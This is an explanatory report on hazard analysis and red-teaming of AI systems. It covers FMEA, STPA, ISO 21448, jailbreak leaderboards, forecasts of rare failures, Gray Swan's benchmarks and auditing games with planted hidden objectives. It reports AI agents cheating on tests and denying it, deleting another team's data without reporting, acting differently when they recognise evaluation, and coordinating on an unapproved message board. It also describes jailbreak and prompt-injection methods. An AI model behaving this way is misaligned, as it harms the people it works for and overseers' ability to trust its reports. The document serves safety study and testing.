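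An FMEA team would list the parts, including the model, the database copy, the connection settings and the nightly backup. If the backup has stopped working, nobody can undo a mistaken deletion. If the connection settings contain the wrong address, the agent will run its tests on real customer records. The team might score the loss of the database 10 for severity, 2 for probability and 3 for detectability, and a slow search page 2, 10 and 3. Multiplying the scores would give both a risk priority number of 60. Shebl and colleagues consider this multiplication invalid because the scores are only ranks, so a severity of 10 isn't five times as bad as a severity of 2. They note that 24 different combinations of scores produce 60.

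A HAZOP team would take each step in turn. For the step "apply the approved change to the live database", the guide words could lead to these deviations:

| Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|
| No | The agent reports success, but the change never reached the database |
| More | The agent deletes all customers instead of only the inactive ones |
| Part of | The connection drops halfway and leaves a mixture of old and new records |
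| As well as | The agent also removes a table that looks unused |
| Early | The agent applies the change before the programmer has approved it |
| Other than | The agent changes the wrong database |

An STPA team would start from the loss of customer data and look at the commands, including the programmer's approval. The programmer could approve a harmful change, approve a change before the test results are in, or give an approval that stays valid for the rest of the day. The team would then ask why a competent programmer would approve a deletion. The programmer might see only the agent's summary, which describes the purpose of the change but not the commands it would run. The shop could then lose its data even though every component worked as designed.

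An imaginative FMEA team could also have thought of the uninformative summary, but the procedure would not have led the team to it. All three teams would probably miss a hazard that involves something outside their diagrams, such as a second agent that changes the same database at night.

### How much the analyses find

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compares STPA with FMEA and with fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Participants who used STPA scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those who used FMEA, and 21% higher than those who used fault trees. They also took an average of 22 and 28 minutes longer, respectively. These differences were statistically significant, but some of STPA's advantage may come from the extra time. FMEA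 had 30% better coverage than fault trees.

A ranking of methods also doesn't show how complete any of them is. If one method found 28% of all hazards and another found 25%, the first would have found 12% more than the second, but both would have missed most hazards.

In 2009, teams at two hospitals in the same English NHS trust separately carried out an FMEA of how staff use two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams identified the same five main steps, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures appeared on both lists, so each team found about a third of what the other found.

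Capture-recapture estimates a total of 50 × 50/17 ≈ 147 failures. Together the teams found 83 different failures, or 56% of that total. The estimate is rough. If both teams had found eight more of the same failures but described them in different words, the true overlap would be 25 and the estimate would fall to 100. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to miss the same failures.

Shebl and colleagues found one such shared gap, omitted doses, when they compared the two analyses with the trust's incident reports. Of 52 reports on the two antibiotics from January 2006 to January 2009, 22 fell within the scope of the analyses. The teams had identified the type of incident in 13 of these 22 (59%). Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The remaining two involved a prescription for the wrong route of administration.

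Adding omitted doses to the lists would have raised the share of incidents covered from 59% to 91%, so a single missing type can matter more than dozens of rare ones. The 59% is uncertain because it is based on only 22 incidents (95% confidence interval about 36% to 79%).

The incidents had happened before the teams met, so the comparison doesn't test whether FMEA can predict new failures. The timing should have made the task easier, because the teams could have looked up the reports. Shebl and colleagues conclude that such teams probably need sources of information besides their own experience. They also asked 56 other health professionals to review the lists, but only three replied. One pointed out that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

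The teams' scores also differed from the incident reports. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, whereas staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams also expected more serious harm. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have been imagining the worst possible effects. It isn't clear which frequencies were more accurate, since staff may not report most errors.

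The evidence from later accidents is much weaker for HAZOP. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute says it has led many thousands of these studies, and that the accidents that occur can be found in the HAZOP report if the team was competent, the documents were up to date and the study covered start-up, shutdown and maintenance. This is a company's assessment of its own work, and it is hard to disprove because the company can attribute any missed accident to a condition that the client didn't meet. The company does give one plausible reason for gaps, which is that some clients don't agree to an analysis of start-up. Feltoe, who also writes as a consultant, says the HAZOP leader is mainly responsible for the quality of the study but warns that problems in the organisation can also compromise it.

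Google tried STPA on the reliability of one of its services. According to Mylius, two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and identified defects. Finding these defects at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for so little work, but people who already know about an incident can easily overestimate how clearly an analysis would have pointed to it. Calculating a detection rate would also require the number of incidents that the analysis would have missed.

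### Known and unknown driving scenarios

Car manufacturers have a standard, ISO 21448, that deals explicitly with unknown hazards. Their older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. But an automated car can also be dangerous when everything works as designed, for example when its emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and stops the car in the middle of the road. ISO 21448 covers such cases, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) considers particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard deals with this "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse.

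In the road-sign example, ISO calls the weakness in the braking system a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. Either the specification or the performance of the system can be insufficient, and the developer may not know about the weakness. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, set out the four areas into which the standard sorts driving scenarios:

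| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers try to reduce the risk from Areas 2 and 3. When they discover that a certain road sign triggers the brakes, the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2. If they then improve the recognition software and show that the car handles the sign correctly, the scenario moves to Area 1.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) goes through the procedure clause by clause. Developers first identify hazardous behaviours of the vehicle and decide how much risk is acceptable. Next, they search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and change the design where necessary. They then test the known scenarios. For unknown scenarios, the standard recommends exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests.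 After release, developers must keep monitoring the vehicles.

ASAM, an automotive standards organisation, describes the standard as requiring evidence that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet other unsafe ones. The standard therefore aims for completeness in terms of probability, so developers don't have to list every type of unsafe scenario or show that Area 3 is empty.

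The example for emergency braking in ISO 21448 uses the rule of three in a slightly different form. If A is the highest acceptable rate of unintended braking per kilometre and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is worse than this, the car has to drive a distance of

τ = −ln(α)/A

without braking unintentionally. With α = 0.05, this is about 3/A. If the acceptable rate were one event per million kilometres, the test would take 3 million kilometres. A single event means that the car has failed, and the developers may not extend the test to make up for it. They have to start a new one, after changing the system if the event was serious enough. The test is also hard on good systems. A car with half the acceptable rate would still have a 78% chance of failing.

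Developers can shorten the test because unintended braking doesn't always cause harm. Suppose another car is close behind in one case out of ten, and its driver fails to avoid a collision in one of five such cases. Then only one unintended braking in 50 causes a collision. If the limit of one per million kilometres applies to collisions, the car may brake unintentionally 50 times per million kilometres, and the test shrinks to 60,000 kilometres. But the result then depends on two more estimates, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that it can be wrong if developers neglect dependencies between such factors. They examined ten approaches to reducing the driving required. All had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace road tests. For highly automated vehicles, the same calculation gives distances too long to drive.

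The test can cover unknown triggering conditions because it counts every unintended braking, whatever caused it. But developers have to identify each hazardous behaviour in advance and run a separate evaluation for it. They also have to argue that the routes sufficiently represent the situations customers will drive in, including ones nobody has thought of.

### Applying the methods to machine learning

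A car can do a limited number of things wrong, such as braking, accelerating or steering at the wrong moment. The hazardous behaviours of a general-purpose AI model are much harder to list, which causes problems for all these methods.

To use FMEA, engineers have to divide a system into components with separate functions. The shop's coding agent uses one model to understand the request, plan the work, write the code and summarise the result, and engineers can't identify a separate part of the model for each task. They could list "the model produces a wrong output" as a single failure mode, but that would cover almost everything that can go wrong.

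A HAZOP team needs a description of the intended behaviour because it looks for deviations from that behaviour. The method works for the step in which the agent applies an approved change. It works less well when the programmer asks the agent to "clean up the database", since nobody has specified which records to keep.

STPA is similarly hard to apply to the agent's commands. If the agent can type anything into a command line, "run a command" is a single control action, and the analysts would have to work out for themselves which of the countless possible commands are dangerous. They can still analyse the approvals, permissions, logs and backups around the model. Mylius recommends STPA for the system in which a model operates and treats the processes inside the model as a separate research problem.

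*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a tool that uses language models to carry out hazard analyses. The hazards it identifies include a call to a model that the tool never logs, results attributed to the wrong model version, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a manipulated system description that steers the analysis. Each leads to a safety requirement. These are all hazards of the software around the model, and engineers could find them without understanding how the model works.

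*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends STPA to the development process and to finer functions of the machine-learning components. It compares this version, DeepSTPA, with ordinary STPA and reports that ordinary STPA identified only some of the hazards, though DeepSTPA took longer and was more complex. The comparison almost inevitably favours DeepSTPA, because analysts who include more control actions will list more unsafe ones. It also cannot show how many hazards both versions missed, because there was no independent list to check against.

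A developer can identify a hazard, such as sensor noise, without knowing when it is dangerous. *When and How Severely* (2026) applies ISO 21448 to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into driving movements, and examines them under different amounts of sensor noise. A single noise limit for all scenarios was stricter than necessary in four of the six studied. Two types of disturbance could also cause the same average error in the planned path but differ in risk, because one caused mostly minor failures and the other mostly severe ones. The paper therefore proposes a separate noise limit for each scenario and a cap on the share of severe failures.

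In 2025, Mylius reviewed the published safety frameworks of the companies that develop the most advanced models and found that none had adopted these methods or described any other systematic way to identify hazards. Some frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts. Cost is one obstacle, but Mylius suggests that language models could do more of the work if the method is systematic, which would make it cheaper to repeat an analysis after each change to a system.

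### Risks that developers name

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined which risks developers have in mind, using model cards from Hugging Face, the documents in which developers describe their models. Of 461,181 cards collected in July 2024, 64,116 had a section related to risks. About 85% of these sections contained nothing substantive, mostly because the developers had left the template text unchanged. Only 9,668 cards, or 2% of the total, named any risk in such a section. *RiskRAG* (2025), which presents a tool that suggests risks to developers, reports that about 86% of cards mention no risks, but it counts the empty sections as mentions.

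The 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks. Rao and colleagues removed duplicates to get 2,863 distinct risks. They compared the mentions with 967 risks that researchers had described, taken from the MIT AI Risk Repository, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The researchers' figure in the first row below is the remainder after subtracting the other categories.

| Category | Named by developers | Named by researchers | Recorded incidents |
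|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers' mentions fall furthest short of the recorded incidents for malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues attribute the gap to how hard it is to predict what people will do with a model. They don't think the researchers' interest in social and economic harm is misplaced, because such harm develops slowly and rarely makes the news as a single event.

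These percentages are less informative about developers' thinking than they appear. Rao and colleagues counted repeated mentions, and 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, so a warning about bias is counted again whenever someone copies it along with a model. The incidents come from media reports, which probably favour some types of harm. They also involve very different systems, including a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray, whereas 62% of the models on Hugging Face are language models. A language model sorted the entries into categories, and on the researchers' risks it agreed with human classifications 83% of the time. Most of the disagreements involved malicious use, misinformation and technical failures.

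The comparison also shows how much attention each risk receives relative to the others, not what share of incidents developers foresaw. Four per cent of 37,401 mentions is still about 1,500, which could in principle include every type of misuse in the database. To find out how many incidents were foreseen, someone would have to check each one against the card of the model involved, as Shebl and colleagues did with the hospital reports. Vague entries would make this difficult. One developer's card lists "outputs realistic faces" as a risk, which could count as foreseeing almost any deepfake scam but would have done little to help anyone prevent one.

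## Red-teaming and what it covers

Malicious use appears far less often in developers' own lists of risks than in the incident record. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to misuse a system or make it fail in other ways before others do. Developers report the results in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Testers can't try everything, so the results depend on what they try.

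### From target to score

The organisers of a red-teaming exercise first choose what the model should not do. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a month-long public contest, in which participants tried to elicit 44 harmful behaviours released in four waves. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 anonymous models, of which 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. This isn't a failure rate that any user would experience, because the participants were competing for $171,800 in prizes and had an incentive to repeat whatever worked.

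About 15,000 people use Gray Swan's contest platform, according to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in Forbes' Bosnian edition. One of them, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, took part in over 1,000 challenges in less than a year and earned $10,000. The challenges included getting models to reveal medical records or print the complete lyrics of a song. Gray Swan uses data from these human attacks to train Shade, an AI agent that continuously attacks customers' systems.

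Eleven system cards for leading models mention Gray Swan, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Tests at different companies may therefore draw on the same set of attacks and miss the same failures.

Experts can also write the attacks in advance. For Scale AI's 2025 benchmark *Fortress*, experts wrote about 1,010 prompts on weapons, political violence and crime. A panel of language models grades the answers, using a scoring guide specific to each prompt. Each prompt also has a harmless counterpart, so a model that refuses everything scores badly on the harmless prompts.

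Automated attacks range from programs that change letters at random to language models trained to write persuasive prompts. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) directly compares random and expert search. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, collected more than 60 published techniques for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. It then ran 1,000 random combinations of these techniques and 500 expert-guided attacks against each of four models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biological weapons.

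| Model | Found by random search | Found by expert-guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Per attack, the experts found about 12 times as many jailbreaks as the other search on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's totals of 448 and 249 equal the sums of the two searches, which suggests that no jailbreak turned up in both. Without an overlap, capture-recapture can't estimate how many more there are. No jailbreaks were found in the other two models, but that result applies only to combinations of techniques that were already public. FAR.AI says that meeting its accompanying minimum standard doesn't necessarily make a model secure.

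### What coverage can mean

Testers often describe how thorough they were by listing what they covered. The list can refer to several things, and a test can cover all of them and still miss a failure:

| Coverage of | Requirement for full coverage | Example of a failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | A prompt on every listed subject | A listed subject in unusual wording |
| Attack types | An attack with every known technique | Two techniques that work only together |
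| Languages | A prompt in every supported language | A conversation that switches between two languages |
| Tools | A task with every tool the agent can use | A web page that makes the agent send an email |
| Length of task | A task in every length category | A mistake that occurs only after the longest test has ended |

Suppose a developer lists 50 topics, 60 attack types, 20 languages, 5 tools and 4 lengths. Each test combines one item from each list, so 60 well-chosen tests are enough to cover 100% of every list. But there are 1.2 million possible combinations, and those 60 tests cover only 0.005% of them.

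Even a test of every combination of topic, language and tool would be incomplete, because a model that passes once may fail on the next run. A failure may also depend on a condition the developer didn't list. The model that filed real visa applications did so after a practice form failed to load, and a developer could have tested every topic, language and tool without including a broken page.

The five measures help testers find obvious gaps, such as a language that nobody has tested. But testers can't use them to calculate what share of existing failures the tests find. They can normally calculate that share only if someone has planted the failures.

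### Forecasts from failed attacks

A request that a model refuses once may still succeed on the next attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a particular behaviour. One refused query might have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and another 1 in a billion, but the two look the same in a test that records only the refusals.

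Jones and colleagues use the difference to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. It is roughly the highest value to expect among n queries. They assume that for large n it follows a power law:

−ln Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

Jones and colleagues estimate c and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. The theory allows three types of behaviour, and the researchers chose the Gumbel type, partly by analogy with the way language models improve during training.

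In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the forecasts are as follows:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 |
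| 1,000 | 10⁻³, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10^(−2.25), or about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 10^(−1.69), or about 1 in 50 |

A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would very probably see no failure. But the forecast is that one query among 100,000 will cause a failure about once in 50 tries.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each. For every prompt, they calculated how likely the model under test was to give one fixed sentence containing the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest of these probabilities among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

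Across all the test sizes, 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the actual value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer who gets a single forecast can't tell which group it belongs to. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the results.

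Looking only for the fixed sentence also misses answers that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore generated 100 to 500 complete answers per query and checked whether they contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would produce the term more than half the time.

They also forecast how system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, would affect its answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no system prompt in the test had pushed this probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

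A large number of small probabilities can matter as much as one high one. If each query is sent once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high in their data even though no single query was likely to succeed.

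The method requires someone to name the behaviour in advance, so a forecast for chlorine gas gives no information about a failure nobody has thought of. The missing mass does cover unknown types of failure, but it can only be estimated from a log that contains failures. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may put it to new uses. Most of their forecasts were for 90,000 queries or fewer, so the extrapolation to billions of queries a day is untested.

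### Repeated attempts at the same request

An attacker can also send the same request many times. The probability that an attempt succeeds differs greatly between requests, so a forecast for a whole set of requests will be wrong if it uses a single average.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They estimate its parameters from n attempts at each request. The share of requests on which no attempt has succeeded then falls as follows when the number of attempts rises to N:

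share unbroken after N ≈ share unbroken after n × (n/N)^α

The parameter α depends on how many requests are very hard to break. If 20% are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 8% will be unbroken after 1,000. If all requests were equally hard, the share would fall to one in 10 million, because each further 100 attempts would leave a fifth of the remaining requests unbroken.

Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 159 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. They used three attack programs, two graders and two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which estimates p separately for each request and extrapolates, had an average error of 12 points. It assigns a probability of zero to any request for which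 all 100 attempts failed, so it tends to underestimate the risk.

The success rates were high. One attack program, which only changes letters and capitalisation at random, eventually succeeded with 93% of the requests on GPT-4.1-mini, according to one of the graders. The formula had predicted 89% and the simpler method 77%. This attack was less successful than a more sophisticated one on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th, so comparing single attempts can rank attacks in the wrong order.

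The good accuracy applies to a tenfold extrapolation, which is much shorter than the hundredfold one from 900 to 90,000 queries. It also holds only for a given set of requests, attack and model. Feng and colleagues warn that the parameters may change if the requests do. They could cut the requests from 159 to 80 with little loss of accuracy, but with 40 the average error rose to 2.9 points.

Most repeated attempts produce the same refusal, which wastes computing time. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, tried to get more varied answers. They first sent 100 requests from each of four benchmarks to the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. More answers per request led to more successful attacks. With 64 answers per request, the success rate also rose when they made the model choose its words more randomly.

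The researchers then developed a method that starts many answers but completes only some of them. After a short opening, it discards answers that are unlikely to become harmful or that resemble others. On several open models, this method achieved about the same success rate as large-scale ordinary sampling, using 8% to 29% of the computation, and found a wider range of failures. The wider range also helped with repairs: attacks succeeded 24% of the time on a model trained on these failures, compared with 36% after training on failures from ordinary sampling.

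Results from such a search can't be used to estimate how often failures occur, because the method selects for unusual answers. Software testers have the same problem with fuzzers that adapt to what they find. Making the model choose words more randomly also changes the system being tested, so some of the failures might never occur with the settings customers use.

### Inputs unlike real use

Red-teamers usually want extreme inputs. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it put them in simulated high-stakes situations rather than ordinary use. It wanted to find the most worrying things the models might try, and did not estimate how likely they were to get the opportunity. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that there are too many ways to design such scenarios for any one research team to explore them all.

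A developer can also build tests from records of real use. OpenAI reports a simulation in the system card for GPT-6 Astra with more than 54,000 tasks from the internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the tasks came from real use, the results are better evidence about ordinary coding work than results from invented scenarios.

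The sample is still limited to what people at OpenAI had asked Codex to do. Outside customers may have less carefully managed systems or use the model for other things, and people may give a more capable model tasks they would not have given the old one. The sample is also small compared with the use of a popular product. A behaviour that occurs in one task in 100,000 would have a 58% chance of never appearing in 54,000 tasks.

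### Short tasks

If an agent takes an unauthorised action once in 10,000 steps on average, a 20-step test would reveal it in only 0.2% of runs, but it would occur in 18% of 2,000-step jobs. If every step carried the same risk, testers could compensate by running more short tasks. But some failures occur only after a long history, such as a conversation in which a user gradually gets a model to stop refusing. iAfrica, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, says Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

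Other failures occur only when many agents interact. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board. A developer could repeat a test with one isolated agent any number of times without seeing this behavior.

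### Models that recognise a test

Language models sometimes write in their visible reasoning that a situation looks like a test. If a model behaves better in situations it identifies as tests, the tests underestimate the risk. Suppose a model identifies 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 1% of all other situations, including real use. The measured failure rate would be 0.2%, a fifth of the rate in real use.

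To correct the figure, a developer would need to know how often the model recognises tests and how much this changes its behaviour. The model's visible reasoning is incomplete evidence, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI's card for Astra lists this recognition, called evaluation awareness, among the limitations of its alignment results. Tests built from real tasks should be harder to recognise, but a simulated tool that responds unusually could still reveal that they are tests.

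The opposite error is also possible, because an agent that believes it is in a fictional exercise might do things it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real. This complicates the results of the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers had given agents access to the real internet. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute was unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real and how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. The actions were incidents in either case, but if the agents thought the scenario was fictional, the actions are weaker evidence of what the same agents would do for a customer.

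### Graders that misjudge

A test can also provoke a failure that the grader misses. In many cybersecurity tests, a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of text, called a flag. If the grader checks only the flag, a model that gets it by forbidden means receives full marks.

The AI Security Institute looked for such cases in five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five used shortcuts, workarounds or prohibited actions. Graders can't rely on the models to report this, because most of them did not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

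CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing at NIST, found similar errors by analysing transcripts, the stored records of model runs. In a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, it found three cases where GPT-5 had solved a task using an answer from the internet, and one where o3 had done so. A software repair test used bugs that real projects had fixed long before, so an agent could look up the newer code. Automatic scoring would have counted these cases as evidence of skill.

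Graders also classify some harmless answers as harmful, and repeated attempts magnify this error. If a grader does this with one harmless answer in 1,000, a request that never produces a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of counting as broken after 1,000 attempts. When Feng and colleagues tested the attack that changes letters at random on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 98% with one grader and 88% with the other. Their formula predicted both figures to within about one percentage point, so its accuracy does not show which grader is right.

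### Gray Swan's 17 benchmarks

Developers produce most of the public data on the safety of their own models. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading models on 17 benchmarks, including ones for manipulative behaviour, excessive use of text, and safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

Faisal describes a benchmark that measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

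GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the benchmark can separate the best models from the worst, but the order among the best is uncertain. Repeating the same scenarios more times would help only a little, because five runs of one scenario are less informative than runs of five different ones.

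Another benchmark tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. iAfrica reports that within 15 attacks, Gemini 4 Argon was compromised 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%. If every attack had the same chance of success, Argon's figure would rise to 79% after 1,000 attacks. The true figure would probably be lower, since some targets are harder to break than others, but an attacker who can keep trying will succeed more than 2.3% of the time.

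Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private tests to AI developers, and Forbes notes that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan publishes the data for each model and environment for free, so outsiders can check the calculations, but they would find it harder to check whether different scenarios would have changed the ranking.

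The tracker can show whether a model has a hazard that Gray Swan chose to test, and whether a new version does better or worse in the same scenarios. It can't show how often the hazard causes trouble in use, because the mix of scenarios wasn't chosen to reflect how often each occurs in use. Good results on some benchmarks are also weak evidence about hazards that none of them tests. For example, Google's Gemini 4 models were the most resistant to prompt injection, but they cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of the reward-hacking tests, and at least seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic did better.

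## Tests with deliberately planted flaws

If someone plants flaws in a system before a red team tests it, they can calculate what share of those flaws the team finds, because they know the full list. Software engineers call this error seeding. AI researchers have adapted it by training language models to misbehave in a particular way and asking auditors to work out what is wrong.

### Error seeding in software

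Suppose an engineer adds 20 errors to a program, and testers who don't know where they are find 15 of them, or 75%. The testers also find 30 native errors, which were in the program already. If they found 75% of the native errors too, the total is

native errors ≈ 30 × 20/15 = 40

and 10 are still hidden. This is capture-recapture with the planted errors as the marked frogs. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* sets students a larger problem, in which testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 actual ones. The same calculation gives 300 actual faults, with 81 still hidden.

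The estimate is rough when few errors are planted. Finding 15 of 20 planted errors is consistent with a detection rate from 51% to 91% (95% confidence interval), which would put the native total between 33 and 59. Finding 73 of 100 gives a proportionally narrower range, from about 270 to 350.

Planting more errors doesn't help if they are easier to find than the native ones. If the testers in the first example found native errors only half as often as planted ones, the program had 80 native errors and 50 are still hidden. This gap is most likely late in a project, when earlier tests have removed the obvious native errors but the engineer's new batch includes obvious ones.

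Engineers also use seeding to compare testing strategies, as *Seeded Faults and Their Locations Design* notes. A comparison needs a weaker assumption, because even when the planted errors are too easy to find, the better strategy can still find more of them.

### Auditing games

Researchers train flaws into language models because they can't insert a faulty line of code into them. They continue training an existing model on conversations that show the unwanted behaviour or on invented documents that describe it. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. In an auditing game, auditors who don't know what the flaw is then try to identify it.

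In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams of people investigate a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. All four teams also looked for the same flaw, so the result doesn't show what share of different flaws one team would find.

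People can't replay a game once they know the answer, and there are few expert auditors. In July 2025, Anthropic therefore presented three AI agents that do parts of an audit. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that one of them, the investigator, solved the game from Marks and colleagues in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It could chat with the model, search the model's training data and use interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic found that the data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning.

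The investigator tended to fixate on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%, a large improvement but smaller than many independent searches should produce. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success and someone could always recognise the right answer among the results, four runs would reach 43% and ten would reach 75%. Either the copies tended to miss the same evidence or the process of combining their findings lost the right answer.

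Anthropic's red-teaming agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many possibly worrying transcripts it produced. The third agent builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher has already described. In 88% of runs, its tests could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. This result measures how well the agent can test for a known problem and doesn't show whether it can discover an unknown one.

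Anthropic had also used the game from Marks and colleagues while developing the investigator. It took steps to avoid tailoring the investigator to that game, but acknowledges that the results may be unrepresentative.

### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

AuditBench is a larger collection of models with planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, training two on example conversations and two on documents. They then trained all the copies not to admit to the behaviour, using a weaker method for one copy in each pair and a stronger method for the other.

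The last step mattered because some of the models confessed to their planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before this step, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations did so for about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and most set-ups gave it one more tool:

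| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
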